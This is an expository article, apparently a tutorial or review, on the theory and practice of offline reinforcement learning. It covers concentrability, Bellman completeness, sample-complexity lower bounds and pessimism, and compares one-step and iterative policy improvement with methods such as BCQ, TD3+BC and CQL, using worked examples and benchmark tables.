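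The concentrability coefficient C measures how well the data covers those pairs. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs and steps, of the probability that π is at a pair on that step to the proportion of the data at that pair. If the squared Bellman error averages e over the data, it averages at most C × e over π's visits. The amount of data required for a given accuracy is proportional to C.

Suppose the new policy always opens the door and then picks y. β opens the door half the time, so the ratio at the first step is 2. β reaches D and picks y in 10% of its trajectories, so the ratio at the second step is 10. C is the larger of the two ratios, 10.

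| Problem, with data from β | Largest trajectory weight | Concentrability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door, then pick y | 10 | 10 |
| Open the door, then pick z | infinite | infinite |
| One state, two actions, 20 steps | about a million | 2 |
| Tree with two branches at each of 20 steps | about a million | about a million |

Bootstrapping therefore helps most when many trajectories pass through the same states. In a tree, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so records from one branch contain no information about another.

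### Representing the targets

Good coverage is not sufficient if the learner uses a function approximator, even when some setting of the weights gives the correct values. This condition, called realizability, is a standard assumption in supervised learning. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result that fitted Q-evaluation can diverge even when realizability holds, with unlimited data and only one weight to learn.

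In a two-state example, the first state always leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. The learner estimates the value of the first state as w and the second as 2w, so w = 0 gives the correct values. With γ = 0.9, the target for both states is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. If the data contains the two states equally often, the regression sets the new weight w′ to 1.08w, which minimizes the total squared error between the new estimates, w′ and 2w′, and the target. The weight therefore grows by 8% every round, and a starting weight of 1 exceeds 2,000 after 100 rounds.

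The approximator can represent the correct values but not the intermediate targets. These targets are equal in the two states, but the approximator's estimate for the second state is always double its estimate for the first. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring that the approximator can represent the targets computed from every function it can represent. With Bellman completeness and good coverage, the amount of data needed no longer grows exponentially with the horizon or depends on the number of states.

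Adding functions to the approximator can break completeness, because each new function brings new targets that the approximator must also represent. In supervised learning, a richer class of functions can only improve the best available fit, but here a larger network might satisfy completeness less well than a smaller one. This makes it hard to choose a network from recorded data alone.

Another approach is to reweight the data. *Fitted Q Evaluation Without Bellman Completeness via Stationary Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) traces the instability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring error. A Bellman update multiplies the distance between any two estimates by at most γ if the distance weights each state-action pair by how often π visits it in the long run. But ordinary regression weights pairs by how often they occur in β's data, which can undo the shrinkage.

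Their method multiplies each record's squared error by an estimate of how often π visits the record's state-action pair in the long run, divided by how often that pair appears in the data. In the two-state example, the agent ends up in the second state forever, so that state gets all the weight. The regression then sets 2w′ = 1.8w, so w shrinks by 10% every round instead of growing by 8%.

Each record needs only one ratio, not a product of ratios over the trajectory. But the data must cover the pairs that π visits in the long run, and the ratios are hard to estimate with neural networks. The ratios also depend on π, so a learner must estimate them again when it changes its policy. Van der Laan and Kallus describe their experiments, which include the well-known seven-state example of divergence, as a proof of concept.

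### Coverage for every policy the learner may reach

An iterative method evaluates a series of policies, each with its own targets and state visits, so data that covers one policy may not cover the next. In the door example, the data covers the policy that picks y, with C = 10, but C becomes infinite once an overestimate leads the learner to pick z.

No one can know in advance which policies the learner will pass through, because that depends on random errors in its estimates. The standard guarantees therefore assume that the data covers every policy the learner could produce, and the amount of data needed depends on the largest C among those policies. Jiang and Xie show that Q-learning on fixed data has the same difficulty. The learned policy's loss compared with the optimal policy depends on Bellman errors both where the optimal policy goes and where the learned policy goes.

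In a deep tree, no dataset can keep C small for every policy. With two branches at each of 20 steps, the tree has about a million final branches. At least one of them gets no more than a millionth of the data, so the policy that leads there has a C of at least a million.

Some large problems do allow good coverage of every policy. If the transition probabilities are a linear function of d features of the current state and action, there is always a data distribution for which C is at most d times the number of actions. With 10 features and four actions, that bound is 40, however many states there are. But the available records may not follow that distribution.

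### An exponential lower bound

If the values are linear in known features, perhaps the data needs to cover only the features. Regression can predict the value of an unrecorded pair if its features are a combination of recorded ones. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that this is not enough. They make two generous assumptions:

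- Every policy's action values are exactly a weighted sum of d known features.
- The data covers all d directions in feature space as evenly as possible.

These assumptions allow ordinary regression to estimate the values accurately from a modest amount of data when there is only one decision. But with H decisions and d features, any algorithm may need a number of samples proportional to (d/2)^H to evaluate a policy. For 10 decisions and 20 features, that is about ten billion samples.

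In this construction, each step has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state. The data covers the ordinary states evenly but never contains the special state. One action leads from any ordinary state to the next step's special state, and every action in a special state also leads there. The policy being evaluated starts in the first step's special state, so it never visits an ordinary state.

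The features of a special state are the sum of the m ordinary states' features for that action, divided by √m. Since values are linear in the features and the m ordinary values are equal, the special state's value is m/√m = √m times an ordinary state's value. The ordinary states' action that leads to the next special state gives no immediate reward, so its value equals that special state's value. Values therefore grow by a factor of √m with each step back from the end.

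Only the rewards in the last ordinary states provide information. Each is +1 or −1, and their average is either zero, in which case the policy's return is 0, or m^(−H/2), in which case the return is 1. With m = 10 and H = 10, the learner must distinguish an average reward of 0.00001 from zero, which takes about ten billion samples.

The errors in fitted Q-evaluation grow in the same way. With a million samples, the error at the last step is roughly 0.001. Each step back multiplies it by √10, so after six steps it reaches about 1, as large as the difference the learner must detect.

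As with the untried action z, the learner has to infer the special states' values from other pairs. Here the inference is exact in principle, but it magnifies noise. Wang and colleagues show that evaluation becomes feasible if the data distribution is close enough to π's, or if the approximator can represent all the targets. If the learner could collect complete returns by running its policies, a polynomial amount of data would also be enough to find a good policy.

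### Full coverage can still be insufficient

The special states are missing from the data, so the concentrability coefficient C is infinite in that construction. Dylan Foster and others later proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021) that good coverage of states and actions does not remove the difficulty. In their problem, C is at most 16 for every policy, and the learner has only two candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right. Any algorithm may still need a number of samples proportional to the cube root of the number of states.

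The agent's only choice that matters is whether to take a known reward or enter a random room from a hidden set of reachable rooms. A reachable room leads either to X, which gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, or to Y, which gives no reward. The other rooms are decoys that no policy can enter, and they lead to Z or Y. The data includes transitions from all the rooms but no rewards from Z.

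| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of rooms that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable room leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a decoy leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Proportion of room records that end in X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Proportion of room records that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Proportion of room records that end in Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The agent should take the known reward in case 1 and enter a room in case 2, but the overall proportions are the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the learner needs several records from the same room, and these are rare when there are many rooms. The value functions do not help either, because Z's reward makes a decoy worth exactly as much as a reachable room.

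The cube root of the number of states is only 100 for a million states, but problems whose states are images have far more. Actions after the first make no difference, so every policy has the same action values. This barrier is therefore separate from the dependence of values on the policy, and would remain even if the policy never changed.

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) compares the decoys to records of a cleaning robot on a shelf it could never reach in use. Data collected by running policies cannot contain unreachable states, but Foster and colleagues prove a second bound for individual transitions from such data. The number of samples must grow either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with C or 1/(1 − γ).

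Che describes a 2024 result by Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári showing that a polynomial number of complete trajectories is enough if the data covers every policy and values are linear in known features. Their algorithm uses sums of several recorded rewards where the features cannot represent a one-step target. The guarantee is still far from practical because the number of trajectories grows like C⁴H⁷d⁴. With C = 2, H = 20 steps and d = 10 features, this is about 200 trillion trajectories for an error of 1 in the return, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

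### Pessimism

The data must cover every policy only because the learner might choose one whose value it has badly overestimated. Pessimistic methods prevent this by ranking policies by a lower bound on their return instead of a best estimate.

Suppose the learner at D estimates y at 10, give or take 1, and z at 12, give or take 30. The lower bounds are 9 and −18, so it picks y, the action with the higher lower bound. If all the intervals are correct, the chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of any alternative. The learner therefore loses, compared with any alternative, at most the gap between that alternative's true value and its lower bound. For y, this limit doesn't depend on how uncertain the estimate of z is.

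One way to get a lower bound on a whole policy's return is to keep every value function whose Bellman errors on the data are small enough to be due to chance, and take the lowest return that any of them gives. If the data covers the policy well, the remaining functions all give similar returns, and the bound is close to the policy's true return. If it doesn't, at least one of them will usually give a low return, which makes the bound low. The learner chooses the policy with the highest bound.

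Jiang and Xie show that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any comparison policy the data covers. The shortfall is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of records and C is the coefficient for the comparison policy alone. In the door example, C is 10 for the policy that picks y, and the infinite C for the policy that picks z no longer matters.

The comparison policy can be much better than β. The data covers opening the door and picking y, which returns 9, although β does this only 10% of the time and averages a return of 3.4. But the guarantee does not extend to the best possible policy. If z were worth 100, a pessimistic learner would still pick y.

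Pessimism also relaxes the conditions on the approximator, but less completely. Although the approximator needs to represent the targets only for the comparison policy, it must still represent the correct values of every policy the learner considers. Otherwise, the learner might discard a policy's true value function, and its lower bound on that policy's value could be too high.

The table lists proven results on whether a polynomial amount of data, independent of the number of states, is always enough to find a good policy under different combinations of conditions. Where the data covers only one policy, a good policy is one that does nearly as well as that policy.

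| What the approximator can represent | What the data covers | Form of the data | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of every policy | All feature directions | Transitions | No |
| Values of every policy | Every policy | Transitions | No |
| Values of every policy, linear in features | Every policy | Whole trajectories | Yes |
| All targets | Every policy | Transitions | Yes |
| All targets, with linear, deterministic rewards | One policy | Transitions | Yes |
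| Values of one policy | One policy | Whole trajectories | No |

Che identifies as an important open question whether whole trajectories that cover one good policy are enough when the approximator can represent every policy's values but not all the targets. She suspects they are, but no proof was available when the tutorial appeared.

Even the positive results are difficult to apply to deep networks. Computing the lower bound described above requires searching over all the remaining value functions for each policy. A simpler method subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimated value, but it needs a reliable measure of uncertainty for every state and action, which is hard to obtain outside linear models. Jiang and Xie note that practical versions of both approaches make approximations that break the guarantees. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, also lowers value estimates,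 but it does so directly, without computing the bound the theory requires.

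## What happens when a policy is improved repeatedly on the same data

Policy iteration works because it re-evaluates the policy after every improvement. With a fixed dataset, every evaluation uses the same records, with the same gaps. The learner can keep re-evaluating and risk compounding its own errors, or it can stop after one improvement and rely on values estimated for the previous policy.

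### One round or many

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney et al., 2021) compares these options by treating them as versions of one procedure. The learner first clones the behaviour policy β from the data. It then alternates between evaluating its current policy and improving it, keeping each new policy close to β.

| Version | Rounds | Training |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1 | 2 million updates of β's values, then 100,000 updates of the policy |
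| Multi-step | 5 | The same start, then 20,000 policy updates and 200,000 value updates per round |
| Iterative | 100,000 | The same start, then one policy update and two value updates per round |

All three versions make 100,000 policy updates in total, so they differ mainly in how often they re-estimate the values. The first evaluation is the easiest because it evaluates β itself, so every target can use the recorded next action as a′. Later rounds also need guesses about the values of actions that were not tried in the data.

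"One-step" refers to the single round of evaluation and improvement. Prudencio and colleagues explain that a one-step method still makes many passes over the data to estimate β's values accurately.

### Errors as a false reward

Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain the risk of further rounds with the formula that links the error in a policy's estimated return to its Bellman errors, applied here to action values. If ε(s,a) is the Bellman error (the estimate minus its average target), the estimate Q̂ for a policy π satisfies

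Q̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Q̂(s′,a′)] + ε(s,a), with a′ drawn from π.

Subtracting the Bellman equation for the true values leaves

Q̂(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) = ε(s,a) + γ E[Q̂(s′,a′) − Q^π(s′,a′)].

The difference on the left appears again on the right, one step later. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives

Q̂(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) + Σ γ^t E[ε(s_t,a_t)], over t = 0, 1, 2, …, starting from s and a and then following π.

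The estimate is therefore the true value plus the discounted sum of the errors along π's path.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues then assume that the error ε is the same for every policy the learner evaluates. This is a simplification, but the argument holds as long as the errors in different rounds are strongly correlated. They tend to be correlated because they depend largely on the data, which never changes, and because most implementations start each evaluation from the previous estimate, which carries old errors forward.

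Under this assumption, ε acts as an extra reward. Q̂ is the correct action value of π in an environment whose reward is r + ε instead of r. The policy improvement theorem applies to that environment, so an exact greedy update never lowers the return there, although it may lower the return in the real environment. Each round can move the policy further towards pairs with a large positive ε, which tend to have little data. The first evaluation is less affected by these errors, because β visits the pairs that the data covers best.

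### Three outcomes behind the door

In the door example with the untried action z, the learner estimates the value of z as 12, but its true value is −10. So ε is 22 for z and zero for every other action, and the learner is in effect solving a problem in which z yields 12. Because β never takes z, the error doesn't affect the first evaluation of the door, which correctly gives 1.8 as the door's value under β.

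A one-step method compares the door's value of 1.8 with the 5 for "safe" and chooses "safe". Its policy would pick z at D, but the agent never reaches D. An iterative method evaluates that policy and raises the door's value to 10.8, so the agent opens the door and gets −9. If an iterative method can choose only recorded actions, it picks y at D, and its second evaluation gives the door a value of 9.

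| Method | Choice at S | Choice at D | Expected return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | safe | z (never reached) | 5 | 5 |
| Iterative | door | z | 10.8 | −9 |
| Iterative, recorded actions only | door | y | 9 | 9 |

Because the one-step method uses the stale value of 1.8, it avoids z and does better than the iterative method by 14. But if the learner can rule out z in some other way, it does worse by 4 when it uses the stale value.

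The protection also depends on where the untried action is. An agent that started at D would choose z after one round and get −10, so one-step methods also keep the policy close to β.

### A gridworld with noisy walls

Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a small problem in which the errors are the same for every policy. The agent moves around a 15 × 15 grid, starting from a random square. Every action in the top right corner gives a reward of 1. Actions in the 29 squares along the left and bottom walls give random rewards with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The behaviour policy mixes 20% of an optimal policy with 80% random movement, and the data consists of 100 trajectories of 100 steps each.

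The learner has a correct model of where each action leads, so it has to estimate only the rewards. If the data contains one attempt at an action in a wall square, its recorded reward has a 31% chance of being positive. After 25 attempts, the chance that the average is positive falls below 1%. With so many noisy squares, a few rarely tried actions are likely to look good by luck.

In the illustrated run, the policy had its highest true value after one round of improvement. Later rounds reused the same reward estimates and spread the overestimates to other squares.

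A small change to the data reversed the result. When the optimal part of the behaviour policy was replaced with a policy that always moves down and left, towards the noisy walls, several rounds of improvement did much better than one. The new data contained more records of the noisy squares, which made the errors smaller. The behaviour policy also reached the good corner less often, so its values were less useful for finding the way there.

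### Separating distribution shift from reuse

Even without repeated improvement, β's data contains little information about a very different policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues wanted to separate this distribution shift from the effect of repeatedly exploiting the same errors, so they ran the iterative version on the HalfCheetah medium dataset and saved its policy at regular intervals.

They then used the cloned behaviour policy to collect 1,000 new trajectories, about as much data as the original set. For each saved policy, they trained a new value function from scratch on the new data. These functions were subject to the same distribution shift as the original one, because their data also came from approximately β, but their errors had not influenced the learner's choice of policy. The researchers measured true values by running each saved policy in the simulator from 1,000 recorded state-action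 pairs.

Distribution shift made the new functions generally less accurate as training went on, with larger errors for policies further from β. But they did not systematically overestimate values as the original function did, so that overestimation seems to come from repeatedly choosing a policy and evaluating it with the same data. In the door example, a new network's estimate of the value of z would also be a guess, but it would not be especially likely to overrate the action that the first network had overrated.

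Similarly, in supervised learning, a model's error is usually lower on its training data than on new data. The control covers only one dataset, so it doesn't show how much each cause contributes on other datasets. Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, introduces a new evaluation rule partly because overestimates can compound over successive rounds.

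### Benchmark scores

The main comparison used the same code for all three versions, with a penalty on the KL divergence from β. The researchers tried six penalty strengths for each version and used the simulator to choose the best. The table gives normalised scores averaged over ten training runs.

| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
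| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker2d, random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

One round of policy improvement scored best on all three medium datasets, by a wide margin for Hopper. More rounds helped on the random data for HalfCheetah and Hopper, although all scores on that data were low.

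In the learning curves, the iterative version often improved at first and then collapsed in later rounds. A stronger penalty could prevent this, but it also kept the policy so close to β that all three versions performed about the same. The one-step version was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty and usually did best with a weaker one.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also reported that their one-step methods beat the best published iterative results on most of the benchmark. That comparison was partly unfair because some of the published scores came from an older version of the datasets, which generally gives lower scores, as Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. When they used the newer version for every method, conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored a total of 698.5 on nine running tasks, and the one-step method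 scored 684.6. One round of improvement is therefore competitive with good iterative methods on these tasks, but not clearly better. The comparison in the table is unaffected, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran all three algorithms themselves.

Goo and Niekum also obtained competitive scores with a different one-step method in *You Only Evaluate Once* (2021). They suggest using one-step methods as a baseline, since an iterative method should outperform them if its extra rounds are worthwhile.

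### When more rounds win

To test how the data affects the comparison, Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed trajectories from HalfCheetah's random and medium datasets. They kept the total amount of data constant and varied the medium share from 0 to 100%. The iterative version did better on purely random data, but the one-step version overtook it when surprisingly little medium data was mixed in.

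Extra rounds of improvement are more useful when the data come from a random policy. Such data cover a wide range of actions, so later rounds have smaller errors to exploit. A random policy's values are also a poor guide to good behaviour, so a single round leaves more to gain. A moderately good behaviour policy has more informative values, but its data usually cover fewer actions.

That guide can be weak. Suppose, for example, that a long corridor has a reward of 10 at its exit, the policy β moves forwards or backwards at random, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The table shows how much more a step towards the exit is worth than a step away from it.

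| Distance from the exit | Difference under β's values | Difference under optimal values |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 10 steps | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| 20 steps | 0.0008 | 0.26 |

β's values rank the two actions correctly at every distance, so with exact values one round would be enough. But at 20 steps, an estimation error of 0.01 could reverse the ranking. Further rounds increase the difference: once the policy near the exit heads straight for it, re-evaluation raises the values further back. Laidlaw and colleagues found that one improvement on a random policy's values was often optimal, but they calculated those values exactly.

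Kostrikov and colleagues found this effect in a small U-shaped maze, with data from one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The one-step values faded too quickly with distance from the goal, and the resulting policy was poor. They also compared methods on AntMaze, benchmark tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze. The data for the medium and large mazes contains few or no near-optimal trajectories, so the learner must combine useful parts of different ones.

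| Maze and dataset | One-step | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 0.3 | 10.6 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 0.0 | 3.0 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
| Large, "play" | 0.0 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 47.5 |

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the method Kostrikov and colleagues propose, propagates values over many steps but trains them only on recorded actions, much like the method that earns 9 in the door example. But repeated evaluation is not enough by itself. TD3+BC, an actor-critic method that penalises distance from the recorded actions, also re-evaluates its policy throughout training, yet it scored close to zero on most of these datasets.

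*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) derives a lower bound on the gain from k rounds instead of one, assuming that the data covers the states and actions an optimal policy would often visit. Up to constants, the bound is a term for the advantage still available in each round minus a term for sampling error. The advantage term is large when β seldom takes the best actions. The sampling error is proportional to √(C*H/N), where C* is the concentrability coefficient for the optimal policy, H is 1/(1 − γ) and N is the number of records. More rounds are therefore worthwhile when β is poor but the dataset is large and covers good behaviour.

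Their experiments support this. In a gridworld, several rounds of policy improvement did better than one when the data was noisy. On seven Atari games with data from a noisy expert, a one-step method did significantly worse than CQL, even though the researchers had tuned the one-step method by testing it in the games.

### When many rounds amount to one

CQL runs for many rounds but lowers its value estimates for actions that the policy is likely to choose but are missing from the data. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues prove in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a method of this type can produce exactly the same policy as a one-step method.

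They analyse a critic that stores each value separately and uses a cross-entropy loss, with a penalty that lowers the values of π's actions and raises those of β's. If the penalty has a coefficient of 1, minimising the loss gives

Q(s,a) = target(s,a) × β(a|s)/π(a|s).

An action that π takes more often than β does therefore gets a value below its target. The next target averages these values over π's actions, weighting each by π(a|s). This weight cancels the π(a|s) that each value was divided by, which leaves an average over β's actions. The targets thus satisfy the Bellman equation for β and converge to β's values, even though the learner is evaluating π.

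In the door example, suppose π always picks y, which β picks 20% of the time. The penalty reduces the value of y from 10 to 10 × 0.2/1 = 2, so the target for the door is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. This is the stale value that a one-step method would use, and repeating the evaluation doesn't change it.

The factor β/π also affects the policy. The learner in this analysis maximises the average logarithm of the values, and the average of log(β/π) is minus the KL divergence of π from β. The learner therefore has the same objective as a one-step method with a KL penalty.

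The exact result also requires positive rewards, exactly computed targets and a learning process that converges. CQL itself uses a squared-error loss, so the proof does not cover it. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore compared CQL with a one-step method in 100 small gridworlds, looking at the states where CQL did not choose the best action. In most of the gridworlds, the two methods agreed in these states much more often than expected by chance. They were most similar when CQL's penalty was moderate.

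The researchers also checked the value estimates against actual returns on four benchmark datasets. The one-step estimates were too low on all four, as expected, because β's values should underestimate a policy that improves on β. CQL is designed to produce underestimates, but it overestimated the returns on two of the four.

This connection may explain why one-step methods and CQL score similarly on the running tasks. Their AntMaze scores are very different, though, so they aren't interchangeable in practice.

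### Several small policy steps

The comparisons so far vary how often the learner evaluates its policy. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, instead ask whether it is better to improve the policy in one large step or in several small ones.

The method starts from TD3+BC and gives the policy a total step size T, where a larger T allows the policy to move further from the recorded actions. It divides T equally among a chain of up to four actors. A penalty keeps the first actor near the recorded actions and each later actor near the one before it. The agent uses only the last actor.

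Several steps can reach policies that no single step can. Suppose each step of size h minimises x₁²/2 + x₂² plus the squared distance from its starting point divided by 2h. From (1, 1), one step ends at (1/(1+h), 1/(1+2h)), while two steps of size 1 end at (1/4, 1/9). A single step needs h = 3 to reach 1/4 in the first coordinate, and its second coordinate is then 1/7 instead of 1/9.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on nine running datasets with 18 values of T. The table gives the average scores.

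| Total step size T | One actor (TD3+BC) | Two actors | Three actors | Four actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

For T above 1.5, with one actor, the average score was below 20 in 53.7% of the combinations of dataset and step size. With four actors, this dropped to 25.0%. The number of actors made little difference at small step sizes.

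These averages exaggerate the practical benefit, because someone using TD3+BC would not choose a step size at which it fails. The researchers also defined the three ranges after seeing the results. In a fairer comparison, they chose the best T for each method using two of the robots and tested it on the third. Four actors then averaged 78.4 and one actor 74.8. Four actors scored 17.1 higher on Hopper and 2.8 higher on Walker2d, but 8.9 lower on HalfCheetah.

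Much of the gain at larger step sizes seems to come from the first actor. With four actors, the first has a step size of only T/4, and it alone supplies the next actions for the critic's targets, so it is equivalent to ordinary TD3+BC with a quarter of the step size. In the middle range of T, the first actor alone scored 70.4 on average, compared with 41.9 for TD3+BC at the full step size. The last actor added about 9 points, with a 95% interval from −5.4 to 23.6. For T between 12 and 20, it added nothing on average.

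A control experiment tested whether it matters that each actor starts from the one before, by keeping all the later actors near the first actor instead. Both versions used four actors. Moving the reference point from actor to actor changed the average score by −0.73, with an interval from −10.6 to 8.1. The effect on individual datasets ranged from −32.8 for HalfCheetah with expert data to +24.9 for Hopper with medium data. The average gain therefore can't be attributed to the moving reference point alone.

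The later actors repeat policy improvement without repeating policy evaluation, because the critic only ever evaluates the first actor. In the door example, if the critic keeps β's values of 1.8 for the door and 5 for "safe", any number of small steps at S will move the policy towards "safe". The learner can't discover that the door is worth 9 until it evaluates a policy that picks y. Evaluating only the first actor also means that an overestimate of an action that only the later actors choose can't enter the critic's targets.

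The last actor can still move towards actions that the critic overrates. When Choi and colleagues used an IQL critic, whose values do not depend on any actor, adding more actors improved performance on one Hopper dataset. But at one of the step sizes they tested, adding more actors made performance collapse on the expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah.

In *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), the learner starts from β and repeats both steps. In each round, it evaluates its current policy, then makes a small improvement with a KL penalty that keeps the new policy near the current one. An exact update gives no probability to actions that the previous policy never takes, so the learner never chooses an untried action such as z. If a table stores the values and each evaluation is exact, the policy approaches the best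 one that uses only recorded actions. The upper bound on the remaining gap after t rounds is proportional to 1/√t.

This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, which get only a few approximate updates in each round. Hu and colleagues found that the straightforward version was often unstable. They suggest that small optimisation errors let the policy drift away from the data and that further rounds make the drift worse. Their practical algorithm therefore adds a second penalty, which keeps the policy close to β in every round.

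## Methods that reduce the errors

An untried action such as z causes errors when the policy picks it, the network overestimates its value, that estimate enters a training target, and bootstrapping carries the error back to earlier decisions. Different methods target different steps in this process, and some instead recompute the values whenever the policy changes. None of these methods removes distribution shift completely.

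### Keeping the policy near the data

Batch-constrained Q-learning stops the policy from picking z at all. When a table stores the values, its target is

r + γ max Q(s′,a′), over the actions a′ that the data contains in s′.

This rule earned 9 in the door example. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, if the environment is deterministic and the data never stops at a state where the episode continues. From any recorded state, that policy is at least as good as β.

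When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the data rarely contains the same action twice. The deep version, BCQ, therefore trains a generative network to produce actions that resemble the recorded ones. It draws n candidates from this network, a second network adjusts each by at most Φ, and BCQ takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. The method is close to behaviour cloning when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and Φ grow.

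BCQ also trains two critics and gives the lower estimate more weight in the target. If the estimates are 8 and 12 and the lower one gets 75% of the weight, the target uses 9. The estimates tend to differ more where data is scarce, so this weighting steers the policy away from unfamiliar states.

On the tasks where ordinary off-policy methods had failed, BCQ's value estimates were stable, and it was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task. One dataset came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this expert, while behaviour cloning did poorly. BCQ requires four networks, and its performance depends on how well the generative one imitates β. Its constraint also doesn't guard against an action that appears in the data with a single lucky outcome.

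Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced most of this machinery with one extra term. Their method, TD3+BC, trains the actor to maximise

w × Q(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

averaged over the recorded states s and actions a. The weight w is a constant α, usually 2.5, divided by the average size of the estimated values. Without this scaling, the balance between the two terms would depend on the units of the reward. The underlying method, TD3, also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, reduces overestimation before the extra term takes effect.

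Suppose the average value is 100, so w = 0.025, and the recorded action is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the critic's estimate rises by 20 per unit of action, the actor chooses 0.25. If the estimate wrongly rises by 80 per unit, the actor chooses 1. A steep enough overestimate can therefore outweigh the penalty.

The squared-distance penalty is also smallest at the average of the recorded actions, which may be a bad action. If half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average is to drive straight into it. BCQ's generative network can propose passing on either side.

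Even so, TD3+BC scored a total of 979 on 15 running datasets, compared with 595 for behaviour cloning and 764 for conservative Q-learning. Fujimoto and Gu note that the conservative Q-learning code they ran gave lower scores than its creators reported. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, while conservative Q-learning took more than four hours. Results were similar for α between 2 and 3 but worse on some tasks at 1 and 4. The best setting can be much lower on other tasks. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used 0.2 for a pair of simulated robot hands.

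Both methods restrict actions only in recorded states, so state shift remains. Fujimoto and Gu ran each finished policy for ten episodes and found that the worst episode often scored far below the average. Every offline method they tested had this problem, but TD3 trained online did not. They suspect that the offline policies sometimes reach states the data does not cover.

### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

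Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put no constraint on the policy and changed the critic instead. In the basic version of CQL, the critic minimises

c × { E[Q(s,a)] with a from π − E[Q(s,a)] with a from β } + ½ E[(Q(s,a) − target)²].

The last term is the usual training loss. The term in braces pushes down the values of the policy's actions and pushes up the values of the recorded ones. If a table stores the values, the minimum is at

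Q(s,a) = target − c × (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1).

Suppose π always picks y at D, where β picks it 20% of the time. With c = 1, the value of y falls from 10 to 10 − (1/0.2 − 1) = 6, and the value of x rises from 0 to 1. The target for the door is then 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, still above the 5 for "safe". With c = 2, the value of y falls to 2 and the target for the door falls to 1.8. This is below 5, so too strong a penalty makes the learner choose "safe" over the door, just as the stale value did.

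The formula has no solution for z because β never takes z, so nothing in the data opposes the downward push on its estimate. The version usually used with deep networks replaces the average over π's actions with log Σ exp Q(s,a), a smooth approximation to the maximum. If the estimates for x, y and z are 0, 10 and 12, about 88% of the downward push falls on z and 12% on y. 20% of the upward push goes to y, so y's estimate rises slightly while z's falls. The downward push on z becomes small once z's estimate is well below the others.

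Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough c, the estimated state value does not exceed the true one. Individual action values may still be too high, as the value of x is here. Without the upward push, no action value would be too high, but the estimates would be lower than necessary. The proof assumes that β gives every action some probability, so it does not cover z.

CQL helped most on datasets that mixed very different policies. On mixtures of random and expert data, it scored 92.5 on HalfCheetah, 91.1 on Walker2d and 110.5 on Hopper, while the best competing scores were 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1. On data from a single policy, it roughly matched or slightly exceeded earlier methods. With 1% of the recorded data from five Atari games, it beat both competitors on all five games, but with 10% it lost on two of them.

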